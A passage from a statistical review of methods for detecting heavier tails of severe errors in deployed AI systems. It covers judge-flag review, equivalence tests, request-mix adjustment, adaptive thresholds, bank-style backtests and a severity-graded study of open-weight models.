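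The operator can detect a change without the correction if the judge's error rates stay constant, because the false alarms largely cancel when one flag rate is subtracted from the other. But the error rates have to be constant to within a few outputs in 10,000, and the judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had an error rate of 2.3% on one catalogue and 21.8% on another.

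### Two-stage review

A better remedy for false alarms is to have people check the flags. In two-stage review, the judge scores every output, and people then check all the flagged outputs and a random sample of the rest. The estimated disaster rate is

c/N + (1 − F/N) × d/m

where N is the number of outputs, F the number flagged, c the number of flagged outputs that people confirm as disasters, m the size of the random sample and d the number of disasters in it.

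With perfect sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, having people check the flagged outputs reduces the required sample from 100,000 outputs per window back to 23,000. They would have to check only about 60 outputs across both windows. If sensitivity is a constant 80%, about 29,000 outputs per window are enough.

The random sample is meant to find disasters that the judge missed, but it is usually too small to do so. Suppose that after the change the operator has 100,000 outputs with 50 disasters, and the judge flags 40 of them along with 100 harmless outputs. People check these 140 and confirm the 40. Ten disasters remain among the other 99,860 outputs, and a random sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none of them. In that case, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 300 missed disasters. If the sample does contain one, it represents about 100, and the estimated total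 jumps from 40 disasters to 140.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) separates what labels establish on their own from what random sampling adds. Without random sampling, the other 98,860 unflagged outputs could all be disasters even if 1,000 are labeled harmless. The limit of about 300 holds only because the operator chose the 1,000 at random. Reviewers who instead pick outputs that look interesting may find more disasters, but they cannot put an upper limit on the number they missed.

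The operator can improve the odds of finding missed disasters by grouping the unflagged outputs by the judge's score and sampling more heavily from those that came close to being flagged. The estimate stays correct on average if the operator samples at random within each group and weights each group by its size. This method works even if the judge's scores are poorly calibrated, as long as they separate risky outputs from safe ones. It helps little with disasters that received an ordinary score.

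#### Severe errors that the judge misses

Two-stage review works worst when the judge does not recognize the new kind of disaster. Suppose the judge catches every disaster before the change and only one in five after it. If the true rate rises from 1 to 5 in 10,000, the confirmed rate stays at 1 in 10,000. Only the random sample of unflagged outputs can then show the change, because the rate of missed disasters rises from 0 to 4 in 10,000. To detect that rise, people would have to review about 15,500 unflagged outputs per window, which is only about a third fewer than the 23,000 outputs they would need to review without the judge.

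Zhang, Wang and Lei studied an ordering agent with this problem. Its gate flagged none of 100 conversations in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects, so reviewing only flagged conversations would have found none of them. The Rogan–Gladen estimator does not help either, because a judge that flags nothing gives it no signal to correct. The missed defects were often memory errors across several turns, such as a wrong cart or an order confirmed after the user had mentioned an allergy to something in it.

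Part of the cause was that the gate did not use the judge's notes. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected fault in 125, but the gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. An operator can avoid this by sending reviewers every conversation with a note and accepting more false alarms. People should also label the random sample without seeing the judge's verdict, because seeing it biases their labels towards agreement.

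Rare user groups need their own samples. *ProxyGuard* (2026) calculates that finding 500 members of a group that makes up 2% of records requires screening about 25,000 records. A random audit of 1,000 outputs would include only about 20 from that group, and 20 clean outputs cannot rule out a disaster rate of about 14%.

### Reporting the size of the tail

An estimate of expected shortfall can depend on only a handful of outputs, even when it appears to use the whole window. READY, the framework of Chatrath and colleagues, therefore requires every tail estimate to come with the effective number of observations that contribute to it. If the sample is too small for a precise upper limit, the operator must report "insufficient evidence" and may not relax the risk limit instead. The operator must also fix the loss function, the tail fraction and the risk limit before seeing the results.

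The rule would expose many weak claims. Chatrath and colleagues hold out 375 cases for the final test in their case study, an audit of patient records, so expected shortfall for the worst 1% would rest on about four cases. The rule sets no minimum, but the calculations above offer some guidance. Detecting a fivefold rise in the rate of disasters takes about 14 disasters across two windows, and detecting a rise in ξ from 0.25 to 0.35 takes about 114 tail outputs per window.

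The number of tail outputs is not always enough to judge an estimate. READY calculates its upper limit with a bootstrap. If a window of 10,000 outputs from the running example contains no disaster, every resample has an expected shortfall of 10 for the worst 0.1%, so the upper limit is also 10. By the rule of three, the true disaster rate could be 3 in 10,000, which would make expected shortfall 37. A report on such a tail should also state how many of its outputs reached the top severity grade and how many separate incidents they came from.

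## When the average or the mix of requests changes too

In the running example, mean severity is exactly 0.199 before and after the change, but an operator with real data can only estimate it. With 1,000 outputs per window, the 95% margin of error around 0.199 is about 0.09 before the change and 0.15 after it. The margin for the difference between the windows is about 0.17, so the estimated mean could rise by 80% without the increase being statistically significant.

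### Showing that the average held steady

A non-significant difference does not show that two averages are equal. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which examines claims that compressed models perform as well as the originals, points out that a small enough evaluation cannot detect any difference. An operator who wants to claim that the average held steady needs an equivalence test, which presumes that the averages differ by more than a chosen margin unless the data show otherwise.

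The operator chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. The null hypothesis is that the averages differ by at least that much. The usual procedure uses two one-sided tests, one for a rise at least as large as the margin and one for a fall at least that large (Lakens 2017, *Equivalence Tests*). If both tests reject at the 5% level, the operator can conclude that the difference lies within the margin. *Making 'null effects' informative* notes that no test can confirm a difference of exactly zero.

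Showing that mean severity has stayed the same takes a lot of data when the tail is heavy. With 10,000 outputs per window in the running example, the difference in mean severity has a standard error of 0.028. Even if the two observed means were identical, the narrowest margin the operator could establish would be 1.645 × 0.028, or about 0.045, which is 23% of the baseline mean. Establishing a margin of 10% with 80% power would take about 164,000 outputs per window, seven times as many as detecting the fivefold rise in disasters. Accuracy takes far less data, and 10,000 outputs per window are enough to establish that it stayed within about 0.7 percentage points.

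#### Choosing the margin

Researchers justify their margins in different ways. *Making 'null effects' informative* describes a margin of 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale, the point at which patients with back pain start to say they feel slightly better. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 percentage points to compare eight top-scoring models, because the gap between them and the next group was 30 to 48 points. It also reports results for 3 and 7 points. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because that is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores.

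A margin based on the standard deviation is dangerous for severity scores. In the baseline window, 0.2 standard deviations is 0.29, so mean severity could more than double and still count as unchanged. A margin based on the harm at stake would be better. Four extra disasters per 10,000 outputs add 0.04 to mean severity if nothing else improves, so with a margin above 0.04, the operator could call the average unchanged even though nothing had offset those disasters. With 10,000 outputs per window, even the narrowest available margin is wider than 0.04.

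*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the tightest margin its data support rather than choosing one. For a comparison of two windows, that margin is the size of the observed difference plus 1.645 standard errors. Readers can then decide whether it is narrow enough. With very large samples, even trivial differences become statistically significant. In *NOLLI* (2026), which compares how language models solve puzzles in English and Korean, four models showed a significant difference between the languages, but all four differences were at most 4.8 percentage points, well within the study's margin of 10.

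To claim that the tail got heavier while the average held steady, the operator needs both a significant tail test and a successful equivalence test. Each test can use the full 5% level, because if the claim is false, at least one of the two null hypotheses is true, and its test will wrongly reject at most 5% of the time. Requiring both tests to succeed reduces power. If each has 80% power and the two are independent, both succeed only 64% of the time.

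### Level, spread, shape and mix

A change in the average can look like a heavier tail. Suppose severity follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the operator counts outputs above 3. If every score increases by 0.2, the share above 3 rises from 0.135% to 0.256%, even though the distribution's shape hasn't changed. Wang's ERRORQUAKE data contain a level shift between easy and hard questions.

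Three other changes have almost the same effect on that count:

- a change in spread, where every score moves 7% further from the mean
- a change in shape, where the mean and standard deviation stay the same but extreme scores become more common (here, a Student's t distribution with 18 degrees of freedom, rescaled)
- a change in mix, where 0.24% of requests now belong to a harder type whose scores average 3 instead of 0

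| Outputs per 100,000 | Above 2 | Above 3 | Above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2,275 | 135 | 3 |
| Higher level | 3,593 | 256 | 7 |
| Wider spread | 3,097 | 256 | 9 |
| Heavier shape | 2,402 | 258 | 24 |
| Harder mix | 2,473 | 256 | 42 |

The operator can tell some of these changes apart by counting the outputs above a second threshold. In a window of 10,000 outputs, about 359 would score above 2 after the level shift, about 240 after the change in shape, and about 247 after the change in mix. The last two counts are too close to distinguish. Above 4, the expected counts are about two for the change in shape and four for the change in mix, so severity scores alone can't distinguish these two changes, and the operator has to look at which requests produced the bad outputs.

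The ratio of the new exceedance rate to the old one can grow with the threshold even when the shape of the distribution hasn't changed. Under the level shift above, it grows from 1.6 at a threshold of 2 to 2.3 at 4. With a power-law tail, however, only a rise in ξ makes the ratio keep growing. A constant added to every loss matters less and less at higher thresholds, and doubling every loss multiplies all the high exceedance rates by the same factor, which is 4 if ξ is 0.5.

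The tail can also get worse while the average improves. Suppose a new version of the system in the running example produces 9,300 harmless outputs, 640 slips, 55 serious errors and 5 disasters. Accuracy rises from 90% to 93% and mean severity falls from 0.199 to 0.169, but disasters are five times as common as before. An operator who examines the tail only when an average gets worse or stays flat would miss this increase.

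#### When users ask different questions

Suppose all the disasters in the running example come from questions about drug doses. These questions make up 1% of requests, and one in 100 answers to them is a disaster. If they grow to 5% of requests, disasters rise from 1 to 5 in every 10,000 requests, even though the system answers every type of question as well as it did before.

Suppose instead that dosage questions fall to 0.2% of requests while the rate of disastrous answers to them rises to one in 20. The overall disaster rate stays at 1 in 10,000. People who ask about doses are now five times as likely to get a disastrous answer, but a monitor of the overall rate can't detect the change.

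Dolin and colleagues recommend separate tests for these possibilities in clinical prediction models. They first test whether the patients' data changed and whether the relation between those data and the true outcomes changed. If either did, they test whether performance fell by more than a set tolerance, and then look for the patient groups that account for the fall. They warn that averages can hide a decline in particular groups.

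Their scheme excludes language models and would need changes for a chatbot. New weights or a serving fault can make outputs worse while the requests and the correct answers stay the same, so neither of the first two tests would raise an alarm. The operator should therefore always run the performance test. Its null hypothesis is that performance fell by no more than the tolerance, so a non-significant result does not show that performance stayed within the tolerance.

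### Extremes whose frequency drifts

Changes in use are often gradual, with extreme losses becoming more common for a few months and then rarer again. Einmahl, de Haan and Zhou (2016), in *Statistics of heteroscedastic extremes*, extend extreme-value theory to records of this kind. They assume that the tails at different times are proportional. If F is a common reference distribution and F_s is the distribution of losses at time s, then for large x

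(1 − F_s(x)) / (1 − F(x)) → c(s)

The function c, called the scedasis, averages 1 over the record. If c(s) is 2, extreme losses are twice as common at time s as on average. The tail index ξ stays the same throughout.

To estimate both, the analyst sets one high threshold for the entire record, then estimates c from the dates of the losses above the threshold and computes a Hill estimate of ξ from their sizes. Einmahl and colleagues prove that the two estimates are independent in large samples, so an analyst can test for changes in frequency and shape separately. The frequency test uses the same calculation as the counting version of Kim and Lee's test.

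Zhou (2016), in lecture slides with the same title as the paper, describes a simple test for ξ. The analyst divides the record into m blocks with equal numbers of exceedances, so that periods with few extremes get longer blocks. If there are k exceedances in total, ξ̂ is the estimate from the full record and ξ̂ⱼ the estimate from block j, the statistic is

(k/m) × Σ (ξ̂ⱼ/ξ̂ − 1)²

If ξ is constant, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. Suppose four blocks of 50 exceedances give estimates of 0.20, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.34, and the full record gives 0.26. The statistic is 7.7, just below the 5% critical value of 7.8, so even a rise from 0.20 to 0.34 could be due to chance.

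Zhou applied the tests to daily returns of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. For 1988 to 2007, the tests strongly rejected a constant frequency of extremes but found no sign of a change in ξ, with p-values of 0.98 and 0.76. When he added the years to 2012, which include the financial crisis, they also strongly rejected a constant ξ. However, *Trends in Extreme Value Indices* (de Haan and Zhou, 2020) used a newer test, which did not reject a constant ξ for 1988 to 2012 but did for 1963 to 2012. The newer test allows a wider range of records with a constant ξ, which may explain the disagreement. An alarm from the older tests could mean that some other assumption failed.

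Like any estimate of ξ, this method requires losses with no upper limit. It also assumes that c changes smoothly, which suits a gradual shift in users better than the release of a new model. The 2016 theory assumes independent losses, but *Statistics for Heteroscedastic Time Series Extremes* (Bücher and Jennessen, 2022) extends it to correlated data and provides a bootstrap test of whether c is constant. As with Kim and Lee's test, c can also rise because all losses grew.

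### Comparing like with like

An operator can adjust for a change in the average or the mix of requests in several ways. Each adds an assumption and hides some real changes.

#### Standardized residuals

The operator can subtract the expected severity for each type of request, divide by the typical spread for that type, and test the tail of the results. This assumes that types differ only in level and spread. The operator should estimate both from the baseline window. If each window is standardized by its own mean and standard deviation, any change in spread disappears, and disasters inflate the standard deviation. In the running example, a disaster lies 70 standard deviations above the mean before the change and only 42 afterwards, so disasters would look milder even though they had become more common. The median and interquartile range are less sensitive to extreme values, but both are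 0 on this rubric because 90% of outputs are harmless, so the operator can't divide by the interquartile range.

#### Thresholds that depend on the request

The operator can instead give each type of request its own threshold, such as the 99th percentile of its baseline severity. About 1% of each type's outputs should then exceed that type's threshold, whatever the mix. This assumes that the types are meaningful and that each has enough baseline data. In a window of 10,000 outputs, a type that makes up 1% of requests has 100 outputs, and only about one of them should exceed the threshold.

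Quantile regression replaces separate types with a formula. The formula might predict the 99% quantile of severity from the topic and length of the prompt. The analyst chooses the coefficients that minimize a lopsided penalty of 0.99 for each point by which a severity exceeds the prediction and 0.01 for each point by which it falls short. With those coefficients, about 1% of outputs lie above the prediction. The analyst can fit both windows together and add a variable that marks the current one. A positive coefficient on that variable means the quantile is higher in the current window for requests with the same topic and length. The result depends on whether the formula has the right form and includes the features that matter. Coarse rubrics cause the same problem here as in other quantile tests.

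#### Reweighting to baseline traffic

Reweighting estimates how the current system would have performed on the old mix of requests. Each current output gets a weight equal to its request type's share of baseline requests divided by that type's share of current requests. If dosage questions grow from 1% to 5% of requests, each answer to one gets a weight of 0.2, and the disaster rate falls from 5 back to 1 in 10,000. The operator can conclude that the increase came from the new mix rather than a change in the system. If dosage questions instead shrink to 0.2% of requests and the answers become more dangerous, each answer gets a weight of 5, which reveals a rise from 1 to 5 in 10,000 that the smaller share had hidden.

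That second estimate is fragile because a window of 10,000 would contain about one disaster, which would count as five. The usual measure of effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, would still be about 9,700. It describes the whole window and does not show that the tail estimate depends on a single output. Reweighting also assumes that requests within a type have not changed, and it gives no weight to types absent from the baseline. If users start asking about a new drug and the operator treats those questions as a new type, the estimate will exclude any disasters among them.

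#### Replaying fixed prompts

The most direct way to hold the mix constant is to run the same prompts through the system before and after a change. The operator can include thousands of dosage questions, even if users rarely ask them. The McNemar test then compares the number of prompts on which only the new version fails with the number on which only the old one does. It ignores prompts on which both versions fail or neither does. This greatly reduces the noise if the same prompts keep failing, but it helps little if disasters occur at random across prompts.

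If the live tail gets heavier and the replayed one does not, a change in requests is the likely cause, provided that the fixed set covers the kind of request that fails. The set becomes less representative as users change, and it cannot reveal failures on questions nobody thought to include. (Replay of real user conversations belongs with the evidence from deployed systems.)

### PromptShift-CRC

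Opoku and Banahene tested whether a threshold works better when it adapts to the type of request. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, study a method that sets a threshold before each answer so that the risk score exceeds it about 10% of the time. A high threshold can trigger a precaution, such as human review. The threshold is roughly the 90% quantile of past scores, with two adjustments:

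1. Past prompts similar to the current one get more weight. If the current prompt is unlike any earlier one, the method relies more on the most recent prompts.
2. After each answer, the method updates the share of scores α that it allows above the threshold. In most of the experiments, α falls by 0.018 if the score exceeded the threshold and rises by 0.002 if it did not. These steps balance when exactly 10% of scores exceed the threshold.

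Opoku and Banahene prove that the update keeps the long-run exceedance rate near 10% for any sequence of scores and any choice of weights. If the system became much worse, the threshold would therefore rise until about 10% of scores exceeded it again, and a chart of the exceedance rate would soon return to normal. An operator using such a method should monitor the threshold instead.

The experiments used three small language models. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 2,565 questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The risk score was 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer. GPT-2 continued 4,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and a classifier scored the toxicity of each continuation. Opoku and Banahene repeated the GPT-2 experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B and a different classifier. They arranged the prompts in blocks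 by subject or by prompt toxicity, so that the mix changed abruptly at known points.

To isolate the effect of the similarity weights, the experiment compared the method with an adaptive method that used the same update and recent window but weighted all prompts in that window equally. The main measure was the exceedance rate just after each block change.

| Data | 90% quantile of risk, lowest to highest block | Exceedance rate, PromptShift-CRC minus matched method (percentage points) | Standard error |
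|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.955 to 0.980 | −0.10 | 0.07 |
| TruthfulQA | 1.000 throughout | +0.13 | 0.09 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | 0.004 to 0.583 | −0.52 | 0.11 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.004 to 0.446 | −0.50 | 0.15 |

The MMLU result is the reverse of the running example. The median risk ranged from 0.097 to 0.551 across subject areas, but the 90% quantile hardly changed because it was already close to the maximum of 1. A fixed threshold did as well as any adaptive one. On TruthfulQA, the 90% quantile was at the maximum throughout.

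On RealToxicityPrompts, the upper quantile changed, and adapting the threshold helped. With GPT-2, the exceedance rate after a change of block was 14.4% for a fixed threshold, 10.0% for the matched method and 9.5% for PromptShift-CRC. But the matched method's rate fell to 9.3% with a longer window and no similarity weights. A method can also reduce exceedances simply by setting higher thresholds. When Opoku and Banahene compared methods at the same average threshold, PromptShift-CRC's advantage shrank to 0.10 percentage points, with a standard error of the same size.

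Most of the benefit came from the update. In simulated streams, removing it raised the post-change exceedance rate from 9.0% to 21.4%. Opoku and Banahene suggest that the similarity weights added little because they group prompts by topic, which is a weak guide to risk. On RealToxicityPrompts, prompts unlike earlier ones were less likely to exceed the threshold, so unfamiliar prompts were not a reliable warning.

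The study concerns the worst 10% of outputs, which are far more common than 1-in-10,000 disasters. The standard errors reflect only different orderings of the same prompts, so they do not show how much results would vary with new prompts or larger models. Still, the experiments are a reason to try a simple adaptive window before building a more complicated adjustment for request type.

### When to leave the average in

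The harm an output does to users depends on its actual severity, regardless of what is typical for that type of request. If every score rises by 0.2 in the normal-distribution example above, the standardized tail is unchanged, but users receive 89% more outputs above 3. A monitor that subtracts the average first would miss this increase. Thresholds that depend on the type of request have the same problem, since a dangerous answer about a drug dose is just as harmful when such answers are common.

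For the same reason, Fan and colleagues prefer to monitor expected shortfall instead of the tail index, since it rises when every loss grows.

Adjustment can also raise an alarm when most users are better off. Suppose the average in the normal example improves by 0.5 while the standardized tail becomes heavier, as in the table above. Outputs above 3 fall from 135 to 80 per 100,000, but outputs above 4 rise from 3 to 8. Whether the change is acceptable depends on how much worse an output of 4 is than one of 3.

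The operator should therefore use unadjusted severity to decide whether to act, and adjusted severity to find the cause. If dosage questions have become more common, retraining the system may be the wrong response, but the extra disasters still require action, such as sending those questions to a pharmacist. The operator should remove a change in level before deciding only when it doesn't reflect a change in harm, as when inflation raises every loss in dollars or a new judge gives higher scores to the same outputs.

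## Simulated data and financial backtests: how often the tests catch a change

Researchers can measure a test's false-alarm rate, power and detection delay on simulated data because they control whether and when the tail changes. With real records, they rarely know exactly when the tail changed, or whether it did. But a simulation cannot show whether real failures follow the distribution the researcher chose. If the simulated tail gets heavier smoothly but a real system starts to produce one new kind of disaster, the measured power may not apply to that system.

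### Changes that come and go

Fan and colleagues simulated series in which each value is half the previous one plus a random shock. The shocks followed Student's t distribution, whose tails get heavier as a parameter called the degrees of freedom falls. This parameter was 16.5 for the first half of each series and lower for the second half. The shocks average zero throughout, so the mean of the series stays the same, but its spread grows as its tails get heavier. In a second set of series, the typical size of each value depended on the previous value, and the change made that dependence stronger.

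They tested for a change in the expected shortfall of the worst 5%, using a 5% significance level and records of 1,000 or 2,000 values. The false-alarm rate was 3.0% for the first kind of series and 2.6% for the second, and power rose with the size of the change. They describe each plotted rate as an average over 100 runs, which is too few for a precise estimate, since three alarms in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate between 0.6% and 8.5%.

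The test did much worse when the change was temporary. Fan and colleagues simulated records of 1,500 values in which only the middle third had heavier tails. As those tails got heavier, the test's power fell to zero and stayed there even at 2.1 degrees of freedom, where the variance of the shocks is about 18 times its original value. A second test, which allows for an unknown number of changes, gained power as the change grew.

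Fan and colleagues suggest that several changes may cancel each other out. They cancel completely only if the test splits the record in the middle, so that each half contains the same amount of heavy-tailed data. If the test splits the record where the tails first get heavier, expected shortfall differs between the two sides, but the test still fails to detect the change. This is because it divides the squared difference by a measure of noise, based on how much the estimates drift within each side, and the return to lighter tails increases the drift on the later side.

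In a simplified record with no randomness, where the expected shortfall of a mixed stretch is the average of its parts, the test statistic peaks at exactly 2, however large the change. An alarm requires 40.1. Random noise can occasionally push the statistic over that level when the change is small, but a large change outweighs the noise, so even these chance alarms disappear.

The second test also compares shorter stretches that begin at the start of the record or finish at its end. The first two thirds of the record contain only one change, so no second change inflates the noise measure there. The test's alarm level is higher, at 138.2, because it adds the results of two searches and makes many more comparisons.

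The same thing happened with real data. Fan and colleagues applied both tests to daily returns of a fund that tracks the S&P 500, from January 2007 to December 2010, a period that includes the financial crisis. The single-change statistic was 1.9, far below 40.1, while the multiple-change statistic was 299.4. The single-change test did raise an alarm on five records of shares and US Treasury bonds that were shorter or covered a different period. However, each of those records contained a known crisis or recession, and Fan and colleagues report no calm periods for comparison, so the five alarms don't establish a detection rate. One of the records covers only about 100 trading days, so its worst 5% is about five returns.

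Faults in AI systems often end too, for example when a developer withdraws a bad release. An operator who runs a single-change test on a quarter's outputs could miss a fault that began and ended during that quarter.

### Counting exceedances at banks

Banks have checked tail forecasts against outcomes for decades. A bank forecasts its value at risk for the next day, usually at the 99% level, and compares the forecast with the actual loss. If the model is accurate, losses should exceed the forecast on about 2.5 days in a year of 250 trading days.

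The economist Paul Kupiec proposed what became the standard test in 1995. For x exceedances in n days and a stated exceedance rate p, the statistic is

LR = 2 × log[ (x/n)^x × (1 − x/n)^(n − x) / (p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x)) ]

The test compares how well the observed and stated exceedance rates explain the data, and a test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With 250 days and a stated rate of 1%, the test rejects the model if there are seven or more exceedances, or none. An accurate model has an 8% chance of a year without exceedances, which raises the actual false-alarm rate to about 9.5%. Most of these false alarms make the bank look too cautious.

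The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, introduced a simpler scheme in 1996. Up to four exceedances in 250 days put a bank in the green zone. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, where it normally has to hold more capital. With ten or more it is in the red zone, and supervisors presume that its model is faulty. If exceedances are independent, the binomial distribution gives the chance of each result:

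| True exceedance rate | Seven or more (Kupiec's test rejects) | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 1.4% | 89% | 11% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 24% | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 3% | 63% | 13% | 65% | 22% |
| 5% | 97% | 0.5% | 19% | 81% |

A bank whose losses exceed the limit twice as often as it claims has only a 24% chance of failing Kupiec's test for having too many such losses, and a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. The yellow zone flags more faulty models than Kupiec's test does. It also flags 11% of accurate ones, which is tolerable because the penalty increases with the number of losses over the limit. An AI operator could similarly add extra human review after a few large errors and halt the system after many.

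Neither scheme measures how far a loss exceeds the limit. The Basel rules have since moved to expected shortfall, which Wang and Yu describe as the rules' main measure of tail risk for banks that use their own models, but the official backtest still counts how often losses exceed value at risk. Expected shortfall is harder to check. Oestmann and Dickhaus note that many tests of it need restrictive assumptions, work only for a fixed sample size, or reach their stated error rate only in very large samples.

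### How many observations an e-backtest needs

E-backtesting, the method of betting against a forecast of expected shortfall, avoids those three problems. Oestmann and Dickhaus ran simulations to find out how much data it needs.

To keep the lifetime probability of a false alarm at or below 5%, Ville's inequality requires the capital to reach 20 before the test raises an alarm. In simulations with correct forecasts for the worst 1% of losses, the capital reached 20 within 1,000 observations in only 0.16% of runs when losses followed a normal distribution, and in 0.11% when they followed a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. The 5% limit must hold even for the worst possible distribution, so the test is very conservative for ordinary ones.

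Oestmann and Dickhaus therefore recommend a lower alarm level of 3.5, based on a rule Shafer suggested in 2021. At this level, false alarms occurred in 3.7% and 3.1% of runs. The risk is higher over longer monitoring. These runs stopped at 1,000 observations, while the power simulations continued to 6,000, and Ville's inequality guarantees only that the lifetime risk of a false alarm is at most 29%. The sample sizes below are for an alarm level of 3.5 and 80% power.

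#### Heavier tails with the same mean and spread

One set of simulations closely resembles the problem of a tail that gets heavier while the average stays the same. The forecaster knows the exact mean and standard deviation of the losses but assumes they follow a normal distribution, although they actually follow a t distribution.

| Degrees of freedom | Expected shortfall, worst 5%: forecast and true | Observations needed | Expected shortfall, worst 1%: forecast and true | Observations needed |
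|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.57, 3.87 | 4,163 | 4.62, 7.00 | 973 |
| 5 | 2.66, 2.89 | 3,058 | 3.44, 4.45 | 1,218 |
| 7 | 2.44, 2.59 | 5,066 | 3.15, 3.77 | 1,680 |
| 10 | 2.31, 2.41 | over 6,000 | 2.98, 3.36 | 2,712 |

Testing the worst 1% of losses takes far fewer observations than testing the worst 5%, although it includes only a fifth as many losses, because the forecast is further off there. With 5 degrees of freedom, true expected shortfall is about 9% above the forecast for the worst 5% and 29% above it for the worst 1%. The heaviest tail, with 3 degrees of freedom, is not the easiest to detect when testing the worst 5%, because expected shortfall is slightly closer to the forecast than it is with 5 degrees of freedom.

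A count of exceedances at the 95% level would misleadingly make the model look too cautious. With 3 degrees of freedom, the true 95% quantile is 2.35, well below the forecast of 2.85, so losses would exceed the forecast less often than expected.

Testing deeper in the tail can delay detection. In another set of simulations, the quantile forecast was correct, but losses beyond the quantile exceeded it by an average of twice the forecast amount. With normally distributed losses, detecting this took 722 observations for the worst 5% and 3,670 for the worst 1%. For the worst 0.1%, with generalized Pareto tails, 6,000 observations were not enough even when the average excess was ten times the forecast. Only about six of those losses would lie beyond the quantile. An operator who does not know how deep in the tail a change will be can split the starting capital between bets at two depths.

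#### The recommended sample sizes

Oestmann and Dickhaus also suggest a rule for planning. If the forecasts of both the quantile and expected shortfall are a fraction d of their true values, the recommended sample is at least

- 14/(1 − d)² for 70% power
- 18/(1 − d)² for 80% power
- 23/(1 − d)² for 90% power

For forecasts at 80% of the true values, the rule recommends 450 observations for 80% power. That is enough for normally distributed losses, which required 384 for the worst 1%, but losses with 5 degrees of freedom required 1,371, about three times the recommended number. The rule is therefore a poor planning guide for an operator who expects a heavy tail. Oestmann and Dickhaus also state that no sample size can guarantee a given power for every distribution.

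#### Risk that is high only some of the time

E-backtests can also miss temporary changes. In one simulation, the standard deviation of losses rose and fell between 0 and 1, while the forecaster assumed a constant 0.8. The forecast was too high much of the time and too low around each peak. The capital reached 3.5 within 1,000 observations in 36% of runs when the size of each bet depended on the whole history, and in 65% when it depended on only the last 50 observations.

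With a long memory, the method kept betting through the calm periods and lost much of what it had gained at the peaks. In another simulation, where the forecasts were always too low, the short memory raised the alarm in 99.3% of runs, against 99.7% for the long memory. The short memory therefore looks like the better choice for a system whose faults come in episodes.

### A simulated clinical model

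Chakraborty simulated a medical risk model over twelve months of use, during which the share of patients with the predicted outcome gradually shifted. In this toy example, described earlier, the expected shortfall of the worst 5% of losses rose from 0.08 to 0.28 while the AUC stayed near 0.83.

The steady AUC is not very surprising, because the AUC depends only on how patients are ranked. It cannot change if the outcome becomes more common but the risk scores of patients with and without it stay the same. Almost any measure that responds to the size of errors would have done better.

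Calibration error, also a standard measure, started to rise after month 4. Both it and expected shortfall had passed their safety limits by month 6, so the example does not show that a tail monitor gives an earlier warning. Nor does it show that the average loss stayed the same. Chakraborty does not specify the loss function or the number of patients, and reports no false-alarm rate. The simulation illustrates his argument about medical evidence, as he intended, but it does not show how often a tail monitor would work in a hospital.

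### From market losses to AI outputs

Banks and AI operators differ most in how much data they have. A bank gets one daily loss per portfolio, so it would need almost 15 years to collect the 3,670 observations required to detect a doubled excess in the worst 1%. An operator who scores 10,000 outputs a day would collect them in about nine hours. Disasters are much rarer than 1 in 100, though. For the same doubling in the worst 0.1%, Oestmann and Dickhaus calculate an approximate lower bound of 18,000 observations. The bound is inversely proportional to the tail fraction, so at 0.01% it would be about 180,000, which the same operator would collect in 18 days.

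The bank knows each loss exactly by the next day. The simulations also use exact losses, since none of them includes a judge that makes mistakes. With a real judge, the tests would have less power than these results suggest. Outcomes are harder to observe in medicine, as they are in AI. Chakraborty points out that health outcomes are sparse and often censored, meaning that the final outcome stays unknown, for instance because a patient moves away. A chatbot operator has the same difficulty when a user acts on bad advice and never reports back.

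In financial data, volatile days follow one another, and the simulated series reproduce this pattern. AI failures cluster within a session or among similar prompts, so two outputs from the same cluster may be hours apart, with thousands of unrelated ones between them. A model in which each value depends on the one before it would not capture this clustering.

The simulated losses are continuous and mostly have no upper limit, while scores on a severity rubric have ties, a maximum and a large majority of zeros. The false-alarm rates that Fan and colleagues measured may therefore not hold for a rubric. In financial backtests, a bank also issues a new forecast every day, whereas the operator of an AI system usually compares outputs with a fixed baseline that is itself uncertain.

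Operators can avoid many of these mismatches by running simulations on their own records. They can build artificial streams by sampling whole sessions of baseline outputs, then add known disasters from a chosen date onwards. Running the monitor on thousands of these streams, with and without the disasters, gives a false-alarm rate and a detection delay for their own rubric and traffic. If the judge scores the added outputs afresh, the results also reflect its scoring errors. Operators can add only the kinds of disaster that someone has already thought of, so the measured delay may be too short for a new kind of failure.

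## Experiments on language models: equal accuracy, different error severity

Wang graded the answers of 21 open-weight models to find out whether real models with the same accuracy differ in how bad their errors are, which a simulation cannot show. The results are in ERRORQUAKE, a single-author preprint posted in June 2026.

### How ERRORQUAKE measures a tail

Each model answered 10,000 factual questions in eight fields, including law, history and finance. A language model wrote the questions at five levels of difficulty. Two model judges then scored each answer from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5. A wrong middle name scores 1, the wrong country of origin for a person scores 2, and an invented court case scores 4. No model judged its own answers. If the two scores were within 1 point, Wang used their mean. Otherwise he added a third judge and took the median.

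He summarizes each model's errors with the slope b from earthquake statistics. If N(m) is the number of errors with severity m or higher, then

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m

With b = 1, each additional point of severity cuts the number of errors to a tenth. With b = 0.5, it cuts the number to about a third, so a smaller b means a heavier tail. To estimate b, Wang chooses a fitting threshold and averages the severity of all errors at or above it:

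b = 0.434 / (average severity − threshold + 0.25)

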